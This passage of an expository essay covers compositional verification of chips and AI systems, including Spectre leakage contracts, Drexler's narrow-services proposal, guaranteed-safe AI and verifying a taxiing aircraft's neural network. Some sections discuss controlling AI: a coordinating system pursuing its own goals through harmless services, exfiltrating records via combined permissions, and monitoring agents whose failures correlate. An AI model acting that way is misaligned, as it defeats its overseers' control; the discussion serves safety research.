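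Dardik and Kang tested their method on the full two-phase commit protocol and on an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB. The MongoDB protocol resembles Raft, an algorithm that lets several servers agree on the same sequence of operations. They report that no existing automatic method could find an inductive invariant for it. Their method found one, but people had to do some of the work. This is good evidence that decomposition can extend what such tools can prove, though two protocols are too few to show how often it will.

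### Interfaces specified by designers

Chip designers often know what their blocks expect of each other, so having them write down these expectations may be easier than having a program discover them. In *Compositional Verification Using a Formal Component and Interface Specification*, Xing, Lu and colleagues (2022) noticed that most of the designs they studied used the same simple handshake. The sender sets a "valid" signal when it has data to send, and the receiver sets a "ready" signal when it can accept data. Data moves only when both signals are set.

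Their method extends an existing way of specifying hardware. Engineers describe each block as if it were a small processor and treat every command at its inputs as an instruction. The description states what each instruction does to the block's lasting state. Engineers also supply a map that links the description to the real design, and a tool generates one property for each instruction.

This was not enough to combine verified blocks, because the properties compare the design with its description only at certain moments, such as when an instruction finishes, while a neighbouring block can react to a signal at any tick. Xing and colleagues therefore add the handshake to the description and generate further properties that check the interface signals both before and at the end of each instruction. If every block passes all its checks, the joined design correctly implements the joined descriptions.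 Xing and colleagues distinguish their method from assume-guarantee reasoning, but both turn separate checks into a claim about the whole design.

One of Xing and colleagues' examples is a link that sends data from one chip to another. It accepts 64 bits at a time, sends them in four steps over two eight-bit channels, and reassembles them on the other chip. They wanted to prove that the receiving side never delivers more items than the sending side has accepted. After 24 hours on the joined design, which had 3,187 bits of memory, a commercial model checker had ruled out a failure only within the first 399 ticks. They wanted to avoid this problem by checking the two sides separately.

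They applied the method to six designs:

- an 8051 microcontroller
- a system that combines an 8051 with an encryption accelerator
- a processing element from FlexASR, a machine-learning accelerator
- the convolution core of NVDLA, another machine-learning accelerator
- the link between two chips
- modules for AXI, the family of connection standards that includes AXI4

In several of these designs, the checks found bugs that the designers confirmed. The method works on parts of real accelerators and doesn't depend on whether a program can find a small assumption, but people still have to write the descriptions and the maps. The handshake also does little to guarantee progress. In one of the paper's examples, a block that has finished an instruction waits for as long as its neighbour isn't ready, so this part of the specification would not by itself rule out a deadlock like the one in the AXI4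 design.

### What AI changes

Language models can now do much of the writing that made these methods laborious. In Lee and Kang's processor proof, AI agents wrote most of the proof, while people designed the initial specifications and had to approve any changes to them.

A helper lemma can come from a person, L* or a language model, because the proof tool checks it in any case. A bad lemma wastes time but can't make a false theorem pass, provided the tool applies the proof rule correctly. Unlike L*, a language model isn't guaranteed to eventually find an assumption that works. But it can draw on comments, documentation and knowledge of similar designs, and it isn't limited to assumptions expressed as automata.

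The same protection does not extend to the property itself, or to assumptions that nobody discharges. If a language model writes an assumption that excludes too much, the proof succeeds and the tool reports no error. Experts make such mistakes too, as shown by the bus specification that Bao analysed and the bugs that escaped Intel's proofs. As proofs take less work, people must spend more of their remaining effort checking the assumptions and the properties being proved. A later case, on emergency braking, combines proofs checked in the language Lean with assumptions that rest on tests.

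When assumptions are easier to write, decomposition is also worthwhile more often, because engineers can try several splits and discard those that fail. But a split may have no small assumption to write. If M1 works only when M2 follows a complicated pattern, any correct assumption has to describe that pattern.

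## The Spectre attacks and what the processor's contract left out

A proof about joined components covers only the behaviour that their contracts specify. The contract between a processor and its programs is the instruction set, the published description of what each instruction does. It defines results, such as an addition putting the right sum in the right register, and requires instructions to appear to run in program order. It leaves out how many ticks an instruction takes and what the processor keeps in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. This is deliberate, because it lets designers make processors faster without breaking existing programs. McMillan's specification for the Tomasulo design had the same gap, since it allowed stalls at any time.

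### How a correct processor leaks

In *Spectre Attacks* (2018), Kocher, Genkin and colleagues showed that attackers can use this gap to read secrets. A program often checks that a request is valid before acting on it. If the check depends on data in main memory, the data may take several hundred ticks to arrive. Meanwhile, a modern processor, like the one Jhala and McMillan verified, guesses the outcome and continues along the guessed path, which designers call speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor restores its registers from a saved copy.

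But the processor does not restore the cache. Suppose the instructions on the wrong path read a secret value and used it to choose the next memory location to read. The processor discards both results, but the contents of the second location are now in the cache, so later reads of it are faster. An attacker who times those reads can infer which location it was, and therefore something about the secret.

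Kocher and colleagues confirmed the problem on processors from Intel and AMD, and on Arm-based phone chips from Samsung and Qualcomm. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the processor undid their results. A functional proof of these processors would not have found the fault, because they produced the results that the instruction set requires. The program also made the right check before reading anything. Together, the processor and the program therefore compute the right results, but they may still leak a secret, because neither guaranteed anything about what an observer can measure.

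Changing the hardware alone can't solve this. In *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, Reineke (2026) describes a program that waits one second if a secret bit is 1 and a hundred seconds if it is 0, which leaks the bit on any reasonable processor. A program that multiplies a number by a secret leaks only on processors where multiplication time depends on the numbers. The programmer has to prevent the first leak, but either the programmer or the hardware designer could prevent the second. Kocher and colleagues concluded that instruction sets need to specify what a processor may reveal.

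### A contract for what an observer may learn

*Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed what is now known as a leakage contract. For each run of a program on the simple machine that the instruction set describes, the contract lists the observations an attacker is allowed to make.

Write C(*p*, *s*) for the list when program *p* starts from state *s*. Write H(*p*, *s*) for what the attacker can see when the real processor runs *p* from *s* with its caches initially empty. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

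- The processor satisfies the contract: for every program *p* and any two starting states *s* and *t*, if C(*p*, *s*) = C(*p*, *t*), then H(*p*, *s*) = H(*p*, *t*).
- The program *p* is secure under the contract: C(*p*, *s*) = C(*p*, *t*) whenever *s* and *t* differ only in secret data.
- Therefore H(*p*, *s*) = H(*p*, *t*) whenever *s* and *t* differ only in secret data, so the attacker sees the same thing whatever the secret is.

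This has the same form as the simple rule, with the contract as the assumption. Hardware designers prove once, for all programs, that the processor meets the contract. Programmers can then check their code without knowing how the processor works.

One of Guarnieri and colleagues' examples is a program with a list A and a table B. The program receives a position and checks that it lies inside A. If it does, the program reads the value at that position and uses it to choose an entry in B. Data beyond the end of A is secret. Suppose A has positions 0 to 15 and the program receives position 20. We can compare two starting states, one where the memory at position 20 holds a 0 and one where it holds a 1.

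The sequential contract exposes the direction of every branch and the address of every memory access in the program's proper execution. In both states the check fails and the program stops without reading A or B, so the two lists of observations are the same. This holds for any position and any secret, so the program is secure under this contract.

The speculative contract also exposes the branches and addresses on the wrong path after each branch, for a limited number of instructions. Each list now includes a read at position 20 of A, followed by a read of B. The read of B is at entry 0 in one state and entry 1 in the other, so the lists differ and the program is insecure under this contract. Adding a barrier instruction that stops speculation after the check makes the program secure under both contracts.

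Cryptographers had long used something like the sequential contract informally, by writing code in which no secret affects a branch or a memory address. Ordinary speculative processors do not satisfy that contract, so such code can still leak. Guarnieri and colleagues proved which contracts several simplified processors do satisfy:

| What an observer may learn | A processor that satisfies the contract | Is the example secure? |
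|---|---|---|
| Branches and addresses on the correct path | One that never speculates | Yes |
| The same, plus branches on wrong paths | One that delays reads from memory until earlier branches are settled | Yes |
| Branches and addresses on correct and wrong paths | Any processor in their model | Only with a barrier |

A processor that satisfies one of these contracts also satisfies those below it. The lower contracts allow faster hardware but leave more work to the programmer.

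To defend against Spectre, the processor in the second row delays reads, but it still violates the sequential contract. A cryptographic program may properly load a secret into a register before the processor makes a wrong guess. If the wrong path contains a branch that depends on this secret, the processor can follow it without reading any more data. The branch's direction determines which instructions the processor fetches, and these instructions also leave a trace in the cache.

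### Why correctness does not imply secrecy

A single run can show that a safety property fails, but a leak shows up only when runs are compared. In the example, a run may leave either entry 0 or entry 1 of B in the cache, and neither is wrong in itself. The leak is that the secret determines which entry is left. A direct check of whether a processor satisfies a leakage contract has to compare four runs, two on the simple machine and two on the real design, which makes state explosion worse.

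Refinement, which requires every run of a design to be one that its specification allows, preserves every safety property but can introduce a leak. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) illustrates this with interrupts, signals that make a processor break off one task to deal with another. The instruction set does not fix which instruction the processor responds after. Suppose a design responds at once if a secret bit is 1 and one instruction later if it is 0. The specification allows both responses, so the refinement proof succeeds, but anyone who can see when the processor responds learns the bit.

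The simple rule works for safety properties because joining components only removes behaviours. But this can break secrecy, because the removed behaviours may be the ones that kept an observer from inferring the secret. The specification allows either response for either value of the secret bit, but the design allows only one response for each value.

Lau and colleagues solve this by requiring that a fixed rule determine every such choice from public information alone. The proof must show that some rule of this kind reproduces the design's behaviour exactly. Designers can still choose any timing that doesn't depend on secrets.

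A multiplier shows how such a proof works. It returns a product after one tick if either number is zero, and takes longer otherwise. Its contract allows the timing to depend only on whether either number is zero. The proof compares the real multiplier with an imaginary copy. When the real one receives a pair that includes a zero, the copy receives two zeros. Otherwise, the copy receives a fixed pair of non-zero numbers. If the two always finish at the same tick, the timing can depend only on whether the pair included a zero.

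Because the multiplier has its own contract, the proof about the rest of the processor can leave out the multiplier's circuit. Lau and colleagues verified a four-stage core with branch prediction and interrupts this way. They then combined that result with an analysis of a compiled encryption program, Salsa20, to produce a single computer-checked theorem that the program's secrets do not affect the timing of the signals the core exchanges with outside devices.

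While working on the proof, Lau and colleagues also found a mistake in their contract. When the core responds to an interrupt, it jumps to an address that the program has stored in a special register. The address therefore affects which instructions run next, but the contract did not list it among the things an observer may learn. This omission had also gone unnoticed in an earlier proof about software. The researchers had to correct the contract before they could complete the hardware proof.

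### Proofs for open-source cores

Most tools for checking leakage contracts assume that the processor computes the right results. The contract's observations describe the run that the instruction set prescribes, so a processor that executed the wrong instructions could leak information the contract doesn't cover. Reineke describes a theorem that lets engineers prove correctness and the absence of leaks separately and then combine the results. Lau and colleagues knew of no processor for which anyone had published both proofs and the combined theorem, and they proved correctness and the absence of leaks together instead.

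Most of the cores in these proofs are small and use RISC-V, an open instruction set. Reineke reports that a tool called LeaVe verified three of them: DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex. Tan, Yang and colleagues model-checked Sodor-2 and a simple out-of-order processor in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024). Another tool, VeloCT, can handle BOOM, a more complex out-of-order core, but proves less. It finds instructions whose timing doesn't depend on their inputs, which excludes branches and memory accesses even when they use only public data.

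Someone also has to write the contract. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2025) presents LeaSyn, a tool that automates much of that work. LeaSyn looks for a contract that is sound, meaning it covers every leak, and precise, meaning it exposes little else. A contract that exposes the inputs of every instruction may be sound, but no program that handles secrets could be secure under it.

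LeaSyn alternates between guesses and counterexamples, much as L* does when it learns an assumption. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a processor that takes 32 ticks to divide, or one tick if the divisor is 0 or 1. An early guess exposes nothing about the divisor. A model checker finds two runs, with divisors 0 and 5, that the contract treats as the same although their timing differs. The next guess exposes the whole divisor. The tool can prove this guess sound, but the guess is imprecise because it also distinguishes 7 from 8, which take equally long. If the engineer lets the tool use observations such as "the divisor is 0" and "the divisor is 1", it can find a contract that exposes only those two facts.

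LeaSyn produced sound contracts for six open-source processors in less than 48 hours each. Engineers still have to supply the list of possible observations, and a poor list leads to an imprecise contract.

### Tests on commercial processors

Outside researchers can't prove anything about Intel or AMD processors because the designs are secret, but they can test them. *Revizor* (2021) introduced a tool that generates random programs and runs each one with many inputs. The tool looks for two inputs that produce the same observations under a contract but different traces in the real cache. On Intel processors, it found Spectre, other known vulnerabilities and some new variants.

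Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended the tool to test the barriers between programs, operating systems and virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. They tested three Intel and three AMD processors for 88 machine-days in total. The tests rediscovered every known type of leak that their set-up could reveal and found four new ones, with only two false alarms. One new leak exposed one virtual machine's cached memory to another. Another let ordinary programs obtain values that the operating system had recently stored. The researchers reported the leaks to the manufacturers in June 2024, and AMD issued four vulnerability notices.

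These results are strong evidence that existing barriers were incomplete. Finding nothing in such tests would be much weaker evidence of security, because random programs cover only a tiny part of what a processor can do.

### What a leakage contract can still miss

A leakage contract protects only against the observer it describes. Lau and colleagues' theorem covers timing from one tick to the next, but not power consumption or attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. It also assumes that memory's response time doesn't depend on the data stored there, and they did not verify a cache. Their core runs one program thread and supports only a small set of instructions.

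Reineke says proofs for complex commercial processors are still out of reach, and suggests designing future processors around a leakage contract from the start. Arm, Intel and RISC-V have taken a step in this direction by specifying instructions whose timing doesn't depend on the data they process. On Arm and Intel processors, programs have to switch this guarantee on. The guarantee doesn't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and researchers haven't yet expressed it precisely as a leakage contract.

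Processors also speculate about more than branches, and the mechanisms can interact. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) describes leaks that occur only when a processor speculates about both branches and writes to memory in the same stretch of code. A program can therefore pass a separate check for each mechanism and still leak on a processor that has both. Programmers would need to check all the mechanisms together, but nobody outside the manufacturers has a complete list. Researchers have repeatedly learned of a new mechanism only when someone found an attack that used it.

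## The proposal to build AI from many narrow services

Chip designers can verify a processor in pieces because they define the boundaries between blocks before verification begins. A large neural network has no such boundaries, since training adjusts its billions of internal numbers together. Engineers could get pieces they can check by building AI systems from separate parts. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed such a design, called comprehensive AI services.

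### What Drexler proposed

Drexler argued that AI development was leading towards a large collection of services. Much writing about advanced AI at the time instead concerned a single agent that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. In Drexler's proposal, each service uses bounded resources and time to perform a bounded task for a client. A translation service, for instance, takes in a text, returns a translation and then stops. It may need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology, but training for quality and efficiency directs that knowledge to the translation. Large services call on smaller ones, and some services build new services. Drexler considers the collection as general as an all-purpose agent because it can develop a service for whatever task a client brings.

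The design's interfaces come from software engineering. A client knows what a service does and how to call it, and can ignore how it works inside. Drexler also separates the systems that build and train a service from the service itself, so a finished service stays the same while people test it.

Drexler expects neural networks to remain hard to understand from the inside, so he puts the controls at their boundaries. A service cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also monitor which other services it calls. A system that organises food production has good reason to call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service that helps synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

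Drexler claims that developers can test each component alone and the system as a whole, reuse components with a good record, and have independent services criticise one another's work. None of this requires formal proof, and two of Drexler's section headings state that keeping a system to its task does not require a formal specification of the task. Drexler does not claim that safe services always make a safe system. Services that interact closely might develop unintended behaviour resembling that of an agent with goals, and Drexler calls for research on how to avoid this. Assume-guarantee reasoning could fill this gap by deriving properties of the whole system from verified properties of its parts.

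### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI developers should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. It describes a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows, by a proof or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In contract terms, the world model is the assumption and the specification is the guarantee.

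Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests and automated attacks are at the lower levels. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the tester knows how much of the system's behaviour the tests have not yet covered. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. Intel's proofs about its execution cluster would reach level 9, but the random simulations that tested the assumptions at the cluster's boundary would reach only about level 3.

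A guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of its world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the AI stays safe for *n* steps according to the model. Then the AI stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a proof covering 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

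The world model often has to include people, whom nobody can predict precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe for every one of them. A model checker treats a block's inputs the same way, trying every value the assumption permits. A longer list makes the guarantee more robust but harder to prove.

### The case for using contracts with services

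Narrow services are easier to specify than general assistants. A specification for a self-driving car can contain traffic rules and a ban on collisions, and one for automated drug research can limit how harmful the proposed molecules may be. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a rule against a chatbot giving "harmful" advice would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of the world in which people follow the advice.

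Some parts of a narrow system are still hard to specify. For example, nobody has written down in logic which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. But engineers can often specify safety for the whole car and work backwards to what the vision component must deliver. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend tools that infer such contracts automatically. One way to do this is to compute the weakest assumption, as the next case shows.

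For some tasks, the learned component needs no contract, because a verifier can check each of its outputs. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is translating a program from C into Rust. A language model writes the Rust version, and the verifier has to prove that it does the same thing as the original. If the model makes a mistake, the proof fails and nobody uses the translation. In the online discussion of a critique by Andrew Dickson, a defender of formal methods extends this to every request an AI makes, arguing that infrastructure should refuse any request that arrives without a proof that it obeys the rules.

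This proposal is the best argument I have found for applying assume-guarantee reasoning to AI systems, because it places the contract on the gate that checks the proofs rather than on the neural network.

The gate is an ordinary program with a few listed inputs, and engineers can verify it as they would a chip block. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines long. The approach works only if the output contains everything needed to check the property. A verifier can compare two programs, but it can't determine from a medical recommendation alone whether the patient will recover. The approach also secures only safety properties, which a gate can satisfy by refusing every request, just as a chip can by never starting.

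### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, funds a similar programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. The original plan included specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that, because frontier AI had advanced so quickly, the programme would stop investing in such systems and broaden the tools instead.

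ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the new aim as an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products. In 2026 the programme also moved the focus of its applied work to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. This brings the programme closer to the chip cases, because much of what a cybersecurity team has to verify is software, which has an exact text that a tool can analyse without proving anything about the AI that wrote it.

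### Six conditions for a contract

The chip cases suggest that a component and its surroundings should meet six conditions before engineers rely on a contract. A service built on a language model has difficulty meeting each of them.

| Condition | Why it mattered for chips | A service built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The interface lists every signal | Free inputs then cover everything the neighbours can do | Developers can list the channels, but a message in ordinary language can mean almost anything |
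| The guarantee is in a precise language | A SystemVerilog deadlock check lost its meaning when the standard changed | Feasible for "the output is a valid date", but not for "the advice is sound" |
| The check covers all permitted inputs | Symbolic simulation covered every pair of operands | Tests cover a small sample |
| The surroundings have a specification | False assumptions about neighbours can hide bugs | Users and web pages come without one |
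| The design stays fixed after the check | Intel re-ran proofs every night because the design kept changing | Providers replace models, and developers edit instructions |
| There is no undeclared channel | Spectre leaked secrets through the cache | Services may share files, memory or a model |

The main obstacles to exhaustively checking a language model are that engineers lack a manageable formula for its output and, for most tasks, a specification to compare it with. The number of inputs is a smaller obstacle. A model that reads 100 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible inputs, far more than the 10^48 pairs of operands for one Intel instruction, but symbolic simulation uses formulas to check the instruction without trying the pairs one at a time.

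Real projects meet these conditions to different degrees. Intel specified what the execution cluster assumed about its neighbours, but only tested whether those neighbours complied. Even meeting all six conditions is not enough without a sound proof rule. The AXI4 blocks had listed signals, precise guarantees and exhaustive checks, but they still deadlocked. The engineers had not ruled this out because their two liveness proofs each assumed the other's conclusion.

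### Would narrow services be competitive?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the proposal with Drexler at length, doubts that developers would keep to it. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks don't divide neatly, which is part of the problem. While writing the critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it along the way and draw on wide background knowledge. It is unclear how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the essay. Ngo accepts that an advanced AI may well contain modules, but objects to making people specify, or even understand, what each one does and how it communicates with the others. In 2019, systems that learned their own internal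 representations were already outperforming those with hand-made ones.

This objection matters for contracts because, if training determines what passes between two modules, there is no list of signals with known meanings for an engineer to write a guarantee about. Ngo adds that if a service didn't need a known task, each lobe of the human brain would count as one, and dividing a brain into lobes doesn't make a person safe. The experiments on automatic decomposition give the objection some support from outside AI, since even for ordinary finite-state designs, some splits needed such large assumptions that checking the whole design was faster.

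Drexler answers that specialisation also has advantages. Complex work in human organisations depends on dividing knowledge and labour, and developers can test and reuse separate components for tasks such as vision or planning. Drexler also argues that optimising a system more strongly for one task leaves it less capacity for anything else. This argument holds when a developer trains a system for a single task, because every unused ability adds to the training cost. It is less convincing when one model can serve thousands of tasks, because the developer then has a reason to train broad abilities once and reuse them.

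Ngo's other main worry is about the system that combines the services. To assign services to arbitrary tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world, and it may have to follow a plan for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them, even if each service was harmless. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that this system would also consist of bounded services, but the question would then again be how well a system divided that way could compete.

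The proof rule doesn't settle this dispute, but it shows what each side would need. Contracts for individual services could limit an overseer only if they excluded harmful combinations of permitted actions. For example, if one service may read customer records and another may send email, contracts that cover each action separately would allow an overseer to email the records to a stranger. To prevent this, someone has to state a property of the whole system, such as "customer records never leave the company", and derive from it what each service must guarantee.

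Competition is also a problem for plans that rely on verified software alone. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that such software would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. ARIA's new plan avoids that objection because general AI agents do the work and the tools check the agents' output.

### Can a proof reach the physical world?

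In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson criticizes the world model, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that people can obtain only rough estimates of what a machine will do in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

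Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that to prove a DNA sequence harmless, a verifier would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point, which nobody can yet make.

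A reader replied that nobody had made the proposal Dickson criticises. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot synthesise *certain* pathogens, which requires checking sequences against a list of known ones but doesn't require simulating bodies. The reply is right about that example, but the narrower guarantee doesn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dickson also treats the programme as a demand for certainty, although its definition of a guarantee includes upper limits on the probability of harm.

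The defender of formal methods in the online discussion gives bridges as a counterexample. Engineers have precise rules for building bridges and tables of material properties, and they know when the rules apply. They could write the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and prove that a bridge designed by an AI follows them. The proof would show only that the design follows the rules. The evidence that such bridges stay up would still come from long experience with real ones.

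Chips depend on the same division of labour, since only tests link the design text to the physical processor. Dickson's first objection therefore applies to hardware too, but proof still replaced most testing of Intel's execution cluster. This was possible because strong evidence supported the remaining assumption, that transistors behave like the gates in the design. For a service that advises patients or negotiates contracts, the corresponding assumption is about how people behave, and the evidence for it is far weaker.

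Dickson also argues that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot can check the proof's logic but can't tell whether the proof describes the system that is answering. This problem is especially serious for internet services. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous inspection of the provider's hardware and code, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental and would remain even with better tools. Young shows that simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so the hardest cases appear to need impractical amounts of computation. That result alone is weak evidence against the method, because deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-complete, and chip-verification tools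 solve large instances of that problem every day. The difficulty of specifying what people mean by "safe" is a more serious obstacle, because faster tools don't remove it.

### When one change affects everything

A chip designer can change one block and recheck it against its contract without redoing the proofs about its neighbours. Machine-learning systems often lack this advantage, as D. Sculley and colleagues at Google explained in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), a paper on problems with such systems in commercial use.

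They summarised one problem as "changing anything changes everything". A model that makes predictions from a hundred inputs learns how much weight to give each one in combination with the others. If one input changes and engineers retrain the model, the weights on the other ninety-nine may change too. If a sensor reads two degrees too high and the model has learned to compensate, even fixing the sensor makes the predictions worse until someone retrains the model.

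The other problem is undeclared users. A team may find another team's predictions in a log file and, without telling anyone, build a program that depends on them. When the other team improves its model, the program can fail for reasons that neither team understands. If the program also influences the model's training data, the two form a feedback loop that appears in no design document. An undeclared user is equivalent to a wire in a chip that is not listed in the interface.

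Language models brought a new version of this problem, because many companies build on a model that another company updates. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran successfully when submitted unedited fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March version. An update can therefore make a component better at its task and still break the system that uses it.

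A contract could have prevented that failure by requiring the output to contain only code, which a simple program can check. But someone would have had to notice beforehand that the system depended on this. A program built around a model may also rely on the usual length of the model's answers, their tone or the order in which they list things, and developers usually don't write these down until they change.

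Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, accept that contracts for learned components will have to change. Their proposals are for machines, such as cars and drones, that use large pretrained models. A contract would record the sensor quality, weather and response times under which a component should work, and engineers would keep numbered versions of it and revise it along with the model and its training data. A vision component would output a confidence score for whether an object is a pedestrian, and "unknown" when conditions fall outside its contract. They stress that writing such a contract alone guarantees nothing. The paper is a research agenda, so it does not measure how often an update breaks a contract or how much work the revisions take.

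### How far AI in 2026 resembles the proposal

AI in 2026 resembles Drexler's design in how it divides work. Developers assign agents separate tasks, connect the agents to tools and to one another, and use AI to build other AI systems. In a later restatement of *Reframing Superintelligence*, written after GPT-4 arrived, Drexler applies the same framework to language models and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

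The components are much less specialised than the original design suggested, because many agents are copies of one general model with different instructions. Drexler expected abilities far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", and gave the example of a translation system that cannot guide a vehicle. A general model that translates can also write software, plan a project and prove theorems, and it keeps those abilities when it is instructed only to translate. ARIA's decision to stop funding specialised systems also suggests that general models have taken over work once planned for narrow ones, as Ngo expected.

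Some of Drexler's controls still work with a shared model. Developers can restrict which files an agent may open, which tools it may call and how long it may run. Ordinary software can enforce these limits, so engineers can write precise contracts for them and check those contracts. Restricting an agent's knowledge is much harder, because every copy contains whatever the model learned in training.

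Sharing a model also weakens the checks that agents perform on one another. Dalrymple and colleagues explain the usual calculation for redundant components. If each of two components fails at most once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both fail at most once in a million. But two agents that run on the same model may misread a document in the same way, so their failures may not be independent. In the worst case they always fail together, and the rate remains one in a thousand. A later case on language-model agents covers measurements of how often agents share failures.

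## A taxiing aircraft guided by a neural network

Some neural networks have a much narrower task than a language model does, so engineers can work out exactly what the rest of the system needs from them. TaxiNet is part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A camera on the aircraft photographs the taxiway, and TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses each image to estimate how many metres the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees it has turned away from it. A controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

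Boeing supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and it must never turn more than 35 degrees from it, because a sharper angle would make it hard to manoeuvre. TaxiNet's outputs always fall inside these limits, so no output can show that the aircraft has already broken one. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues at NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing calculated the conditions TaxiNet's outputs must meet for both properties to hold.

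### Separating the camera from the controls

The system is divided into two components, M1 and M2. M1 contains the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves in response to commands (the dynamics). M2 contains the camera and the network. M1 passes the aircraft's true position and heading to M2, which returns estimates of them. A model checker can search M1, but M2 is hard to search because it includes a large network and a camera whose images depend on light, weather and marks on the ground.

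The researchers divided positions and headings into ranges to give M1 a finite number of states. The coarsest setting has three positions (left, centre and right, each about 5.3 metres wide) and three headings (left, straight and right). The controller can turn left, go straight or turn right.

They first checked M1 with perfect estimates and found no errors, so any remaining danger came from wrong estimates. They then let the estimates take any value at every step, as a chip engineer does with a block's free inputs. With unrestricted estimates, the aircraft in M1 can leave the taxiway.

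### Computing the safe sequences

The researchers wanted the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on M2 that keeps the whole system safe. They computed it directly from M1, without L* and without any data about the network:

1. Mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far as an error, and hide any signals that the assumption may not mention.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If a state leads to an error through steps that the network cannot prevent, such as the aircraft's own movement, mark that state as an error too.
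3. Merge states that the remaining signals cannot tell apart. If any state in a group is an error, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Permit any sequence that M1 could never take part in, because forbidding it would achieve nothing.
5. Delete the errors and every step that leads to one. What remains is a state machine that accepts only safe sequences.

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight, and the network wrongly estimates that it is heading left. The controller turns right, which puts the aircraft on the right of the taxiway, heading right. Going straight would now take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the angle limit. Only a left turn is safe, so the assumption rules out every estimate that would lead to a different command. These include "centre, heading straight", which the assumption allowed a step earlier. Whether the assumption allows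 an estimate therefore depends on the estimates before it.

The researchers computed one version of the assumption that mentions both true and estimated values, and another that mentions only estimates, because an aircraft in service doesn't know its true position. The estimates-only version stayed small as they made the ranges of position finer:

| Ranges of position | States in M1 | States in the assumption | Time |
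|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The assumption has these sizes because it has one state for each combination of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach, which is 7 of the 9 combinations at the coarsest setting and 301 of 303 at the finest. It tracks where the aircraft really is, using only the starting point and the estimates. This is possible because, in the model, the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the movement.

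If a gust of wind or a slippery patch moves the real aircraft somewhere the model M1 does not predict, the assumption will track the wrong position and may allow a dangerous estimate. Proving the simple rule's first premise for M1 does not show that M1 describes the aircraft correctly.

### Which errors are harmless

From the version with true and estimated values, the researchers extracted local specifications, each of which applies to a single image. One covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centre line and heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees to the right. The network may give any of three answers:

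- The aircraft is near the centre and heading right.
- It is on the right and heading straight.
- It is on the right and heading right.

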